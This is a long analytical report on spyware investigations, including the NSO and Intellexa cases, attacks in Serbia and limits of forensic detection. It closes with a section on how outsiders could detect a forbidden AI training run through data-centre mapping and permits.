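The US government went further against Intellexa. In July 2023 the Commerce Department added Intellexa and its affiliate Cytrox to the Entity List. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and five companies, and that September it sanctioned five more people and another company. Financial sanctions are harsher than an Entity List entry because they freeze any property the target has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Banks in other countries often refuse sanctioned customers too.

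On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three people, including Hamou, from the sanctions list, saying that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Dilian stayed on the list. Eight weeks after the removals, the Athens court convicted Hamou.

NSO was still on the Commerce Department's blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), even though American investors had taken control of the company the previous year. Bromley and Maletta say the United States has led in using export controls and sanctions against spyware companies, and they see no prospect of UN sanctions on the trade. They think the EU could take over if the US government loses interest. The EU has sanctioned some buyers of surveillance technology but has been much less willing to act against sellers, several of which are based in its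 member states.

### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp had an advantage over any laboratory because the attacks passed through its own servers. In May 2019 its engineers discovered that someone was exploiting a flaw in the voice-call feature. A call could infect a phone even if nobody answered. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and counted about 1,400 targeted devices. It then asked the Citizen Lab to help identify the owners, and the lab found more than 100 journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society among them.

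WhatsApp sued NSO in California that October. NSO argued that it was immune because it acted for foreign governments, which delayed the case until January 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal. WhatsApp could then demand NSO's internal documents and question its employees under oath.

Their testimony cast doubt on NSO's consistent claim that its customers operated Pegasus. According to the evidence, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. After the lawsuit began, NSO also built another way into phones through WhatsApp, which it used until some time after May 2020. A court exhibit that became public in 2025 listed 1,223 of the targets by country, across 51 countries, including 456 in Mexico. The list covered only about two months of attacks, but it was more complete than anything laboratories had produced since they began studying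 Pegasus in 2016.

Even a court could not get all the evidence from NSO. When the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ordered NSO to hand over the Pegasus source code, it offered instead to let an Israeli citizen inspect the code in Israel. Hamilton penalised NSO for this. In December 2024 she ruled without a trial that NSO had broken American and Californian computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She found, among other things, that an NSO server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

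In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that Judge Hamilton thought the punitive damages excessive. In October 2025 she limited them to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, which is less than many governments have paid for a single spyware contract.

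Her other decision that month, a permanent injunction, could have harmed NSO more. It forbids NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, or developing or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, without WhatsApp's permission. NSO also had to destroy any code that depended on the platform. It asked for a suspension while it appealed, arguing that the injunction threatened its existence.

In June 2026 WhatsApp told the court that NSO was breaking the order. It said it had disrupted attempts to trick users into opening malicious links and found 23 new accounts that it attributed to NSO. The evidence was a written statement by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta. He said the accounts had signatures Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing, including registration patterns and connections to servers that NSO controlled. He did not describe the signatures themselves.

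Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that NSO had violated the injunction. She did not find that NSO had obeyed it. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her as saying that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave. WhatsApp had told her that disclosing its methods would make spyware harder to catch. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

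Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable, but so is the judge's position. A court that punished a company based on one employee's undisclosed method would have no protection against an honest mistake. Courts can accept evidence under seal or appoint a neutral expert, and either would have let someone outside Meta examine the signatures. But sealed evidence might still have gone to NSO's lawyers, and WhatsApp evidently preferred losing the motion to risking exposure of its methods.

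The laboratories have the same problem with their private lists of phone traces and server fingerprints. Readers may accept a "high confidence" finding because the Citizen Lab has a good record, but a judge deciding whether to impose a penalty needs evidence that the other side can challenge.

### Serbia

In November 2023, civil society groups reported attempts to hack two activists in Belgrade. In December 2024, Amnesty published evidence that the Serbian authorities were using tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of people in custody, then installing spyware that Amnesty named NoviSpy. Cellebrite said in February 2025 that it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its products. A month later, Amnesty reported Pegasus attacks on two journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network.

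None of this stopped the attacks. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation reported 14 more targets, including a member of parliament and a local official, in what it called the country's largest documented wave of attacks. Many of the targets belonged to the student-led protest movement that began after a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024, killing 16 people. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections in March 2026.

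This investigation began with Apple's threat notifications, as Yambio's case had. Citizen Lab examined one activist's iPhone and found that Pegasus had infected it between December 2025 and January 2026 through an iMessage exploit that required no click. Apple has since fixed the flaw.

Amnesty found a new version of NoviSpy on two other devices. Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, reports that one infection followed a police interview during which officers took a student's phone. Investigators examined the other device after a media outlet that favours the ruling party published private messages from it. The circumstances of both cases point to the Serbian police or secret service. The Pegasus infection is harder to attribute because it happened remotely, and Starks notes that researchers rarely learn which customer was responsible.

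Seven weeks later, on 19 October, the Citizen Lab reported new cases in *Targeting Democracy* (2026). It concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. Apple had also warned Rade Bajić, who investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. The lab treats Apple's warning as strong evidence that someone targeted Bajić, but has not announced an infection.

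Researchers have exposed spyware attacks in Serbia in each of the last four years. The earlier exposures may have helped later victims, since activists now know what an Apple warning means and whom to call. The operators seem to have carried on as before, possibly because a government already facing mass protests thinks another Citizen Lab report makes little difference.

NSO says that its spyware is for fighting terrorism and crime and that it halts any abuse it discovers. It could presumably find out which of its customers attacked the rector of Serbia's largest university. John Scott-Railton told Starks that NSO had "spent a decade promising reform".

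### When a company does cut off a customer

Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia. But according to Sandvik, the Citizen Lab found that Russian authorities later used a Cellebrite tool to extract information from a human rights activist's phone.

The company could end the contract, but police already had the equipment. They use it on phones they physically have, so it can keep working without a connection to the manufacturer. Such a tool becomes less useful only gradually, as people switch to phones it cannot open. Spyware that attacks phones remotely is easier to shut off because it needs new exploits and working servers.

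For the same reason, a manufacturer's promise to stop selling is a weak remedy for abuses involving seized phones. To stop existing customers from using the product, the manufacturer would have to build in an expiry date before the first sale.

### Does exposure deter abuse?

The main evidence that exposure deters abuses is what has happened to companies. FinFisher collapsed during a criminal investigation that began with an analysis of one app. NSO came close to default after the American listing and lost a buyer. Italy revoked Hacking Team's global licence after the leak. Some investors and staff have presumably stayed out of the business because of these examples. Exposure also helps Apple and Google fix flaws, which can make a multimillion-dollar exploit worthless without government action.

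Sceptics can point out that the trade survived all of this. Predator was still in use in 2025, Pegasus in 2026, and Candiru's staff have a new employer. On this view exposure is a cost of doing business, which vendors pass on to governments that can easily afford it. The delays make the cost smaller still:

| Case | First public finding | Official result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFisher in Turkey | May 2018 | Criminal charges, May 2023 | 5 years |
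| WhatsApp attack | May 2019 | Damages award, May 2025 | 6 years |
| Pegasus Project | July 2021 | US listing of NSO, November 2021 | Under 4 months |
| Predator in Greece | April 2022 | Convictions, February 2026 | Nearly 4 years |

The American listing is the exception, and even that looks slower if the clock starts with the first Pegasus discovery in 2016.

All four results were also directed at companies or their managers. Officials who order surveillance have faced much less risk of consequences. Hungary and Spain, for example, cite national security when victims ask who spied on them, according to Rijtano. In Italy, the parliamentary committee that confirmed the surveillance of two activists also declared it lawful.

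Poland has gone further than most countries, because voters removed the government that had bought Pegasus. In 2024 the new justice minister reported that the authorities had used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Laboratories had publicly identified only a handful of them. Some of the 578 were probably legitimate suspects, but Krzysztof Brejza was running the opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. The anti-corruption bureau had requested the surveillance. Brejza told Rijtano that the operators took 85,000 messages and that state television broadcast doctored versions of some. The criminal investigations are still moving slowly, although the current government was itself a target of Pegasus and has a strong reason to pursue them.

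In June 2023, after a long inquiry, the European Parliament tried to speed things up by recommending an EU fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory that could examine phones and prepare evidence for courts. It also wanted governments to notify people they had spied on, and to give independent bodies the data needed to investigate abuses. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry committee, says that "nothing has been done". Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted its report, thinks matters have got worse because governments have seen that abuse has no consequences and "feel safe, untouchable".

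In 't Veld's explanation fits the evidence better than a general claim that publicity deters abuse. Exposure has worked where the exposed party needed something from people who disapproved, such as a bank loan, an American component or an export licence. Intelligence services need none of these. Their own government funds them and can classify the file.

Nobody can measure the deterrent effect properly, however, because examining phones doesn't reveal when a police chief has decided against buying Pegasus for fear of a scandal. The rising number of known cases may partly reflect better detection, since Apple and WhatsApp now warn people whom nobody would have warned in 2016. Exposure may have prevented a good deal of abuse, but in Serbia, researchers have returned year after year and found new victims each time.

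## What outside investigations miss

Working out how much of the rise in known cases is due to better detection requires some idea of total spyware use. Intelligence agencies and researchers have tried to count parts of the market, but they have counted different things, and nobody outside the trade has a full list of customers or victims.

### Estimates of the whole market

The best-known estimate comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In April 2023 it reported that more than 80 countries had bought intrusion software over the previous decade and that "irresponsible use of spyware" almost certainly affected thousands of people a year, according to ITV News' *Cyber attack crimewave fears* (2023). By April 2026 its count had risen to around 100 countries, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The estimate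 of thousands of victims is easy to believe, because the court exhibit in WhatsApp's lawsuit listed 1,223 targets of one company, attacked through one app, in about two months.

According to Breaking Defense (2025), Michael Casey, then head of the US government's counterintelligence centre, gave a similar figure, saying that "nearly 100" countries had bought advanced spyware for breaking into mobile phones. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Britain and the United States share much of their intelligence and may have relied on the same sources. Neither government has published its list.

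The British figure also seems to be a running total. A country that bought a system in 2014 and soon abandoned it would still count, so the total could keep rising even if half the buyers gave up. Some of the 20 or so countries added since 2023 may have bought their tools years earlier. Annabel W, an analyst at the centre, explains in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* that the underlying judgement was hard because "capability" could mean how sophisticated a product is, how well it does what the buyer wants, who has it, or how easily others could get it. Her team decided to assess all of these.

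Researchers working from public evidence have reached a lower number. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or phone-extraction tools between 2011 and 2023, of which they classed 44 as autocracies and 30 as democracies. An earlier version of their inventory, from December 2020, listed 65. Some of the increase may be because press attention after the Pegasus Project brought out more details about vendors.

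Other counts are even narrower, or cover sellers instead of buyers. Recorded Future found evidence that at least 16 countries used Predator or Candiru's spyware from 2024 to 2026, according to VPN Central's *AI Surveillance and Biometric Databases Expand Government Monitoring Risks Worldwide*.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence | About 100 countries | Bought commercial intrusion tools at some time |
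| Feldstein and Kot | At least 74 governments | Bought spyware or phone-extraction tools, 2011–2023 |
| Recorded Future | At least 16 countries | Used Predator or Candiru's spyware, 2024–2026 |
| Bromley and Maletta | 43 companies in 18 states | Made spyware as of August 2025 |
| Atlantic Council | 561 entities in 46 countries | Had some link to the spyware market, 1992–2024 |

Dividing 74 by 100 does not reliably give the share of buyers that outsiders have identified. The British list is secret, so nobody can check how many of the 74 are on it. Some of the 74 may have bought only phone-extraction tools, which the British total may not include. The two counts also end three years apart. And the British analysts use "all-source information", which presumably includes published research, so some countries may be in the British total only because outsiders found them.

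Dividing the number of buyers by the number of makers gives a worse estimate of customers per maker. With 100 countries and 43 makers, each maker would have an average of 2.3 customers, yet Hacking Team had sold to 35 countries. Governments also buy from more than one supplier. Feldstein and Kot cite the Citizen Lab's finding that Egyptian operators were using Pegasus and Predator at the same time on the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour.

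The makers that forensic reports have named most often are Hacking Team, FinFisher, NSO, Candiru, Intellexa and Paragon. Six out of 43 is also the wrong fraction for judging how far investigators have got, because FinFisher had closed before August 2025 and can't be among the 43. Bromley and Maletta didn't name the companies they counted, partly to avoid harm from a mistaken entry, so no outsider can match the two lists. They also included a company only if it described such a product itself or two independent sources did. Makers that avoid publicity and that nobody has exposed are therefore missing from both their count and the forensic reports.

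### Who and what goes unseen

Deibert told The Record that his lab's detection is "partial, it's never comprehensive". The cases it finds also differ from the ones it misses. This selection bias is a more serious problem than a small sample, because a few hundred cases drawn at random would give a fair picture of the rest. But a case has to get past several obstacles before anyone hears of it.

An outside investigation can start only after the victim asks for help. Targets see no sign of an attack that needs no click, so those who come forward have usually received a warning from Apple or WhatsApp, or know someone who has. Activists who already distrust their government are more likely to ask than, say, a tax official whose minister wants to know whom she talks to.

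An outside investigation also needs a laboratory to accept the case. Amnesty's Security Lab cannot respond to requests from outside civil society, according to Amnesty International's *Support against digital attacks* (2024), but governments are interested in many people outside it. According to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*, British intelligence says the targets of commercial spyware now include bankers and wealthy executives.

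Feldstein and Kot quote a breakdown of the people whom reporters identified from phone numbers on the Pegasus Project list: more than 600 politicians and government officials, 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and at least 65 business executives. Journalists and activists, the laboratories' usual clients, make up less than a third of these. Not all the phone numbers belonged to confirmed targets, and reporters probably found public figures easiest to identify, but the list still suggests that the typical person of interest to a Pegasus customer is a politician or an official. Such people may have government security staff to check their phones, but those staff have little reason to publish what they find.

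Investigations are also more likely to miss victims who have no local expert to help them. Yambio had a digital security expert to screen his phone, and Serbian activists had the SHARE Foundation. Without such a partner, a victim must find a foreign laboratory, trust it with years of private messages and perhaps explain the problem in a second language. A high number of known cases in a country may therefore reflect good local help rather than more spyware. Server scans can partly correct for this by revealing an operator in a country where nobody is checking phones, but they rarely identify the victims.

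War makes spyware harder to investigate. *Hidden Spyware Use in War May Be More Widespread Than We Realize* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) notes that investigators may never get access to a phone in a conflict zone, or may get it only after the evidence has gone. The best-documented case is Armenia, where at least twelve public figures and officials were targets of Pegasus between 2020 and 2022. A less well-documented case is Syria, where a magazine reported in 2025 that an app containing a widely available spying tool had probably compromised thousands of army officers' phones. Soldiers do not normally send their phones to NGOs for examination, and Natalia Krapiva of Access Now suspects that more spyware is used in war than researchers know about.

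Even when a phone reaches a laboratory, it may hold too few records to show whether it was attacked. Google has begun to address this on Android with a feature called Intrusion Logging. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) calls it the first feature from a major manufacturer designed specifically to help investigators detect advanced attacks. Amnesty spent a year helping Google with the design. CyberScoop reported that the feature records events such as someone unlocking the phone, gaining physical access to it, or installing and removing spyware. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, says investigators could now find an attack months later, whereas the logs they used before were "too often partial and short-lived".

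For now this will help relatively few people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches Android Spyware Forensics Tool for High-Risk Users* reports that the feature works only on Google's Pixel phones with Android 16 or later, and that the owner has to turn it on. Mostly, people who already think they are at risk will do so. Investigators will get better evidence about the kind of victim they already see most, and the gap between the cases they see and the ones they miss may widen.

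#### When the product changes or is unknown

Deibert says that spyware companies constantly change how they infect devices in order to defeat forensic analysis. An outsider who sees detections drop after a report therefore cannot tell whether customers have become more careful about whom they target or the maker has changed its product.

Customers can also switch products. Feldstein and Kot found that governments moved from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru as the older firms declined. These suppliers are expensive, and Feldstein and Kot also describe a second tier of small firms and freelance hackers, many of whom use free or cheap code. Such spyware may be easy to detect but hard to attribute, because so many groups use the same code.

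Serbia may be an example of switching to lesser-known spyware. Ó Cearbhaill told CyberScoop that the use of NoviSpy with Cellebrite's unlocking tools seemed to be a response to the growing difficulty of using products such as Pegasus. If he is right, pressure on the famous companies moved some of the abuse to NoviSpy, which no laboratory knew to look for until Amnesty identified it.

Some governments can make their own spyware instead of buying it. Deibert has "no doubt" that agencies such as the US National Security Agency have technology that his lab might never detect. Scott-Railton told Congress that commercial companies probably cannot match what the US government can do to phones and computers. Deibert also believes that the United Arab Emirates is developing its own tools, though he has no specific evidence of what they are. Investigators do occasionally catch state-made spyware. In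 2016, the security company CrowdStrike described a tool that a Russian hacking group had used against Ukrainian artillery units.

The Pall Mall Process does not cover state-made tools, as Panagiotopoulos notes, and Feldstein and Kot leave them out of their inventory. If a government stopped buying Pegasus because it had built a replacement, every count of commercial spyware would fall, which would look like success even though the government's critics were no safer.

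Finally, a company can sell spyware without anyone finding a victim. In the second edition of the Atlantic Council's market map, Sarah Graham, Jen Roberts and Nitansha Bansal identify ten companies in Mexico that resold spyware. They report that these companies had been operating since at least 2011, but the first edition, published in 2024, included none of them. The companies' contracts with the Mexican government appear to have disguised both the product and NSO's role as its maker. Researchers learned about them mainly through leaks, documents that later Mexican governments released, and tracing the people involved.

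The map's other additions also show how much the first edition missed. Of 130 new entries, 43 are for entities established in 2024. The other 87 are for older entities, some of which had become connected to the spyware trade only recently, while others had been part of it for years. Company registers in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands give researchers little or no information, so the map is probably least complete in some of the places that matter most.

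Even when investigators know that a state has surveillance tools, they may not know how it uses them. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* lists 19 countries as having advanced surveillance technology but "not known to typically use" it unlawfully. Some of these governments presumably follow the law, but others may have escaped detection because no victim asked for help.

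### How long discovery takes

Investigators often identify a company years after it enters the market:

| Company | Earliest sign of activity | First public technical finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO | Resellers operating in Mexico by 2011 | Pegasus captured, August 2016 | About 5 years |
| RCS Lab | Reselling Hacking Team's spyware by 2012 | Its own Hermit spyware identified, 2022 | About 10 years |
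| Discover-Tech | Company registered, March 2020 | Advertising attacks exposed, October 2026 | 6½ years |
| Paragon | Interview with *Forbes*, 2021 | WhatsApp's warnings, January 2025 | 3 to 4 years |

These delays are approximate, because a company can exist for years before it has a working product. RCS Lab, an Italian firm, sold Hacking Team's software to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan before researchers at Lookout linked the firm to its own spyware, Hermit. Nobody has established when RCS Lab began making Hermit, so the true delay may be much shorter than ten years. For Discover-Tech, the earliest documented attack was in 2024, about two years before publication.

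The table is also biased in the other direction, because it can include only companies that somebody eventually found. A vendor that started selling in 2015 and is still hidden has a delay of at least eleven years. The average delay for all vendors is therefore probably longer than the average for known ones.

The delay in discovery also makes it look as if fewer companies entered the market in recent years than actually did. If discovery typically takes five years, investigators will find most companies that entered in 2024 around 2029. A government that introduced a restriction in 2024 might see few new vendors in the next two years and credit its policy, when investigators hadn't yet found the rest.

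### Estimating the unseen from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete searches gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch can't have missed many of the fish in the lake.

Suppose that one laboratory has found 40 infected phones in a country, and a second laboratory has found 30. These numbers are invented. Twenty phones are on both lists, so the second laboratory found half of the first one's cases. If it also found half of all the infected phones in the country, then its 30 cases are half the total, and the total is 60. As a formula:

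N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both. Together, the laboratories know of 50 different phones (40 + 30 − 20), so the estimate implies 10 more that neither has found.

The calculation depends on the two searches being independent, meaning that a phone on the first list is no more likely than any other infected phone to be on the second. Spyware laboratories' searches are far from independent, because the same warnings from Apple and the same local groups lead people to all of the laboratories.

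Suppose the country has 120 infected phones. If two laboratories independently found 40 and 30 of them, they would have about 10 in common (40 × 30 / 120), and the formula would give the right total. But if both drew on the same circle of activists, they might have 20 in common, and the formula would give 60 (40 × 30 / 20), half the true number. The laboratories' work therefore appears more complete as their sources become more alike.

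Victims whom neither laboratory would ever examine are an even harder problem. The banker and the army officer have no chance of being on either list, so the overlap between the lists contains no information about them. At best, the formula estimates how many phones are infected among the kinds of people who go to laboratories.

Shared methods have the same effect as shared victims. Many groups use the toolkit that Amnesty International maintains, so victims of any product it cannot detect will be missing from all their lists. Investigators also help each other. After Google found spyware attacks on Android users in the United Arab Emirates, Amnesty's lab found related activity in Indonesia, Belarus and Italy. Amnesty International UK says it published the web addresses involved so that other groups could investigate. This is sensible if the aim is to protect people, but it means that a second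 group's discovery is not independent of the first.

The estimate can also be too high. Amnesty's lab sometimes refers people to another organisation, and if laboratories divide up the cases, their lists will overlap less. Anonymity can also hide overlap. If the two laboratories in the example failed to recognise that 5 of their 20 shared cases were the same people, m would be 15 and the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. For activists in one country, though, the larger problem is probably that laboratories find victims through the same sources, which makes the estimate too low.

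Lists from different kinds of source would work better. WhatsApp could see attacks on people who had never heard of the Citizen Lab, so comparing its records with a laboratory's cases would be a fairer test, at least for attacks through WhatsApp. A complete customer list, such as the one used to calculate that the Citizen Lab's recall for Hacking Team was 60 per cent, is better than any estimate.

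### Threats to the investigators

All of this detection depends on a few organisations. Amnesty's Security Lab develops and maintains both of the field's standard open-source tools with help from outside contributors. If it lost its funding, groups in many countries would have to find someone else to update the tools as phones and spyware change.

Funding for surveys of the spyware market is just as uncertain. The Open Society Foundations, a private funder, supported SIPRI's survey of spyware makers, but such grants usually cover a project with an end date. A single count cannot show whether the market is growing, and a later count may not be comparable if it uses different definitions.

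Lawsuits can remove evidence that is already public. Graham and colleagues note that a handful of the sources behind the Atlantic Council's map went offline after court orders, and the council cannot republish copyrighted material to replace them. Readers may no longer be able to check those entries. Even a claim that fails in court, like the second one against the Greek journalist, takes the defendant time and money to fight. A large newspaper may be able to afford that, but a digital rights group with a few employees may prefer to leave a company's name out.

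Investigators are also targets. Amnesty International's *Fellowship* mentions that Amnesty staff are among the people spyware users have unlawfully targeted. A forensic analyst's phone may contain the names of victims who have not gone public, messages from sources, and notes on which traces the laboratory can recognise. One successful infection could expose dozens of people and help a company hide its product. Laboratories have to spend part of their limited budgets on guarding against such infections.

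Outside investigators depend most on the companies whose products they examine. Apple and WhatsApp send warnings to suspected victims, and Apple and Google decide what records a phone keeps. These companies have reasons to help, since spyware damages their reputation and WhatsApp's owner has been in court with NSO for years. But they have no general obligation to continue, and they publish too little about how they choose whom to warn for outsiders to judge how many victims they miss. If Apple stopped sending warnings, the number of known infections would probably fall, and governments that use spyware could present the fall as evidence of their restraint.

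## What a forbidden AI training run would show to outsiders

Most spyware investigations begin with a victim who hands over a phone. If a company or government broke a halt on AI training, outsiders would have no such device to examine. The developer would train the model on specialised chips in a building it owns or rents, for months in the largest cases, without touching anyone else's phone or computer. If the finished model later harmed people, they might well complain, but the breach would be over by then.

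Server scans would not help much either. The Citizen Lab could find Pegasus servers because infected phones had to reach them over the public internet. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other and don't need to respond to requests from outside.

Outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as buildings, power supplies, job advertisements and what the developer publishes or sells. But permitted work produces most of the same traces. *Data Centers*, a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, notes that large sites may be used to experiment on, train and deploy AI models. The draft agreement used in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would let companies keep running their existing models for customers. A busy data centre would therefore be normal during a halt.

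### Capacity, activity and the forbidden act

Evidence of capacity shows that somebody has enough equipment for a forbidden run, and evidence of activity shows that the equipment is in use. Neither proves that anyone has trained a model above the agreed limit or, under a broader halt, done banned research.

| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling units, substations | Capacity | The same building can train models or serve customers |
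| Building and air permits | Planned capacity | Plans change, and many places publish no permits |
| Heat and power use | Activity | Permitted work uses power too |
| Chip purchases | Capacity | A purchase doesn't show where the chips ended up or what they do |
| Job advertisements | An intention to do certain work | Permitted work needs similar skills |
| Publications | Research, including banned research | Secret projects don't publish |
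| Models better than declared work explains | A possible breach | Other explanations exist, and nobody outside can test a hidden model |

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators cause pollution. The application often gives the number of generators and their capacity, and sometimes includes blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. None of these documents would show what the chips will compute.

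Job advertisements are weaker evidence. An advertisement for engineers to run training across thousands of chips would look odd during a halt, but a company serving a popular model also needs people who can manage thousands of chips. A secret project could also recruit without advertising. Scher mentions that financial intelligence might detect hiring, but this would require payroll or bank records that outsiders don't have.

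### Counting data centres from above

The most thorough public attempt to measure capacity is Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. In one case, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

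A warehouse can look much like a data centre from above. The researchers therefore look for three features that few warehouses have together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the number and diameter of the fans, the researchers estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate the power available to the computers:

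IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water listed in a permit gave about 212 MW. They estimate computing capacity by dividing the power by the amount each chip needs. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the company was buying at the time.

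Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference figure where another source was available for comparison. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

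Epoch AI's map has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute's estimate that in November 2025 the map covered 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the institute put the map's coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage is a kind of recall, the share of what exists that has been found. Spyware researchers can rarely calculate recall, but Epoch AI can estimate it by comparing its map with a separate database of chip sales.

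Most of the sites on the map are in the United States and belong to companies that announce their plans, apply for permits and sometimes boast about their sites, so the 46 per cent figure should not be read as the chance that the map includes a secret training site. 404 Media also quotes the entry for Colossus 2, a site near Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running there. They based this partly on gas turbines that looked connected and partly on Musk's own posts, and a company breaking a halt would presumably post less.

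Outsiders may map a site well and still not know who uses it. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Satellite tracking helps most by giving early warning of new sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years. A government that started building a huge site after signing a halt would probably attract attention long before it could train anything there. But a company that already had such a site could switch it from permitted to forbidden work without any new construction.

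Some of the best information may not be public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells the results to companies.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Outsiders can sometimes measure activity as well, as a case in Memphis, Tennessee, shows. In June 2024 xAI began converting a former factory there into a data centre called Colossus 1. The local utility was still upgrading the grid, so xAI brought in gas turbines for power. In January 2025 it applied for an air permit for 15 of them.

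The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents community groups, suspected there were more turbines and arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, another nonprofit. On 9 April 2025 the centre announced in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. The photographs didn't prove that all 35 were running, and the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were.

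The centre had also commissioned thermal images, which can distinguish a running turbine from an idle one by its heat. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that the images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35. The programmer Willison, who followed the dispute on his blog, compared that number with the mayor's claim. He also quoted the argument that xAI needed no permits because temporary sources of pollution could stay for up to 364 days.

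The consequences were limited. In May 2025, according to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the site received a 150 MW grid connection and xAI began removing its temporary turbines. The company may have planned to remove them anyway. The county health department had already accepted that the turbines were exempt, and in July it approved the permit for 15 turbines. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center had hoped that the department would step in, but he told reporters for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that it never did.

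By then xAI was preparing to do the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where it installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates its thermal drone footage of the turbines to late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency restated that such turbines need a permit in advance.

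Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, described the growth of the Southaven plant in a letter to Musk (Pallone, 2026). He used documents from a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had filed in April. The plant had 18 turbines by the end of August 2025, at least 27 by early January 2026, 57 by May and at least 60 by June. By the company's own figures, they could generate at least 1,445 MW. Pallone wrote that the lawsuits have provided some of the only transparency about the company's operations. The drone could show that turbines were hot on one day in January, but the court papers showed how their number grew over time.

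In June the US Department of Justice intervened on the company's side, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and national security because the armed forces used xAI's model, Grok. Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean air plan. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

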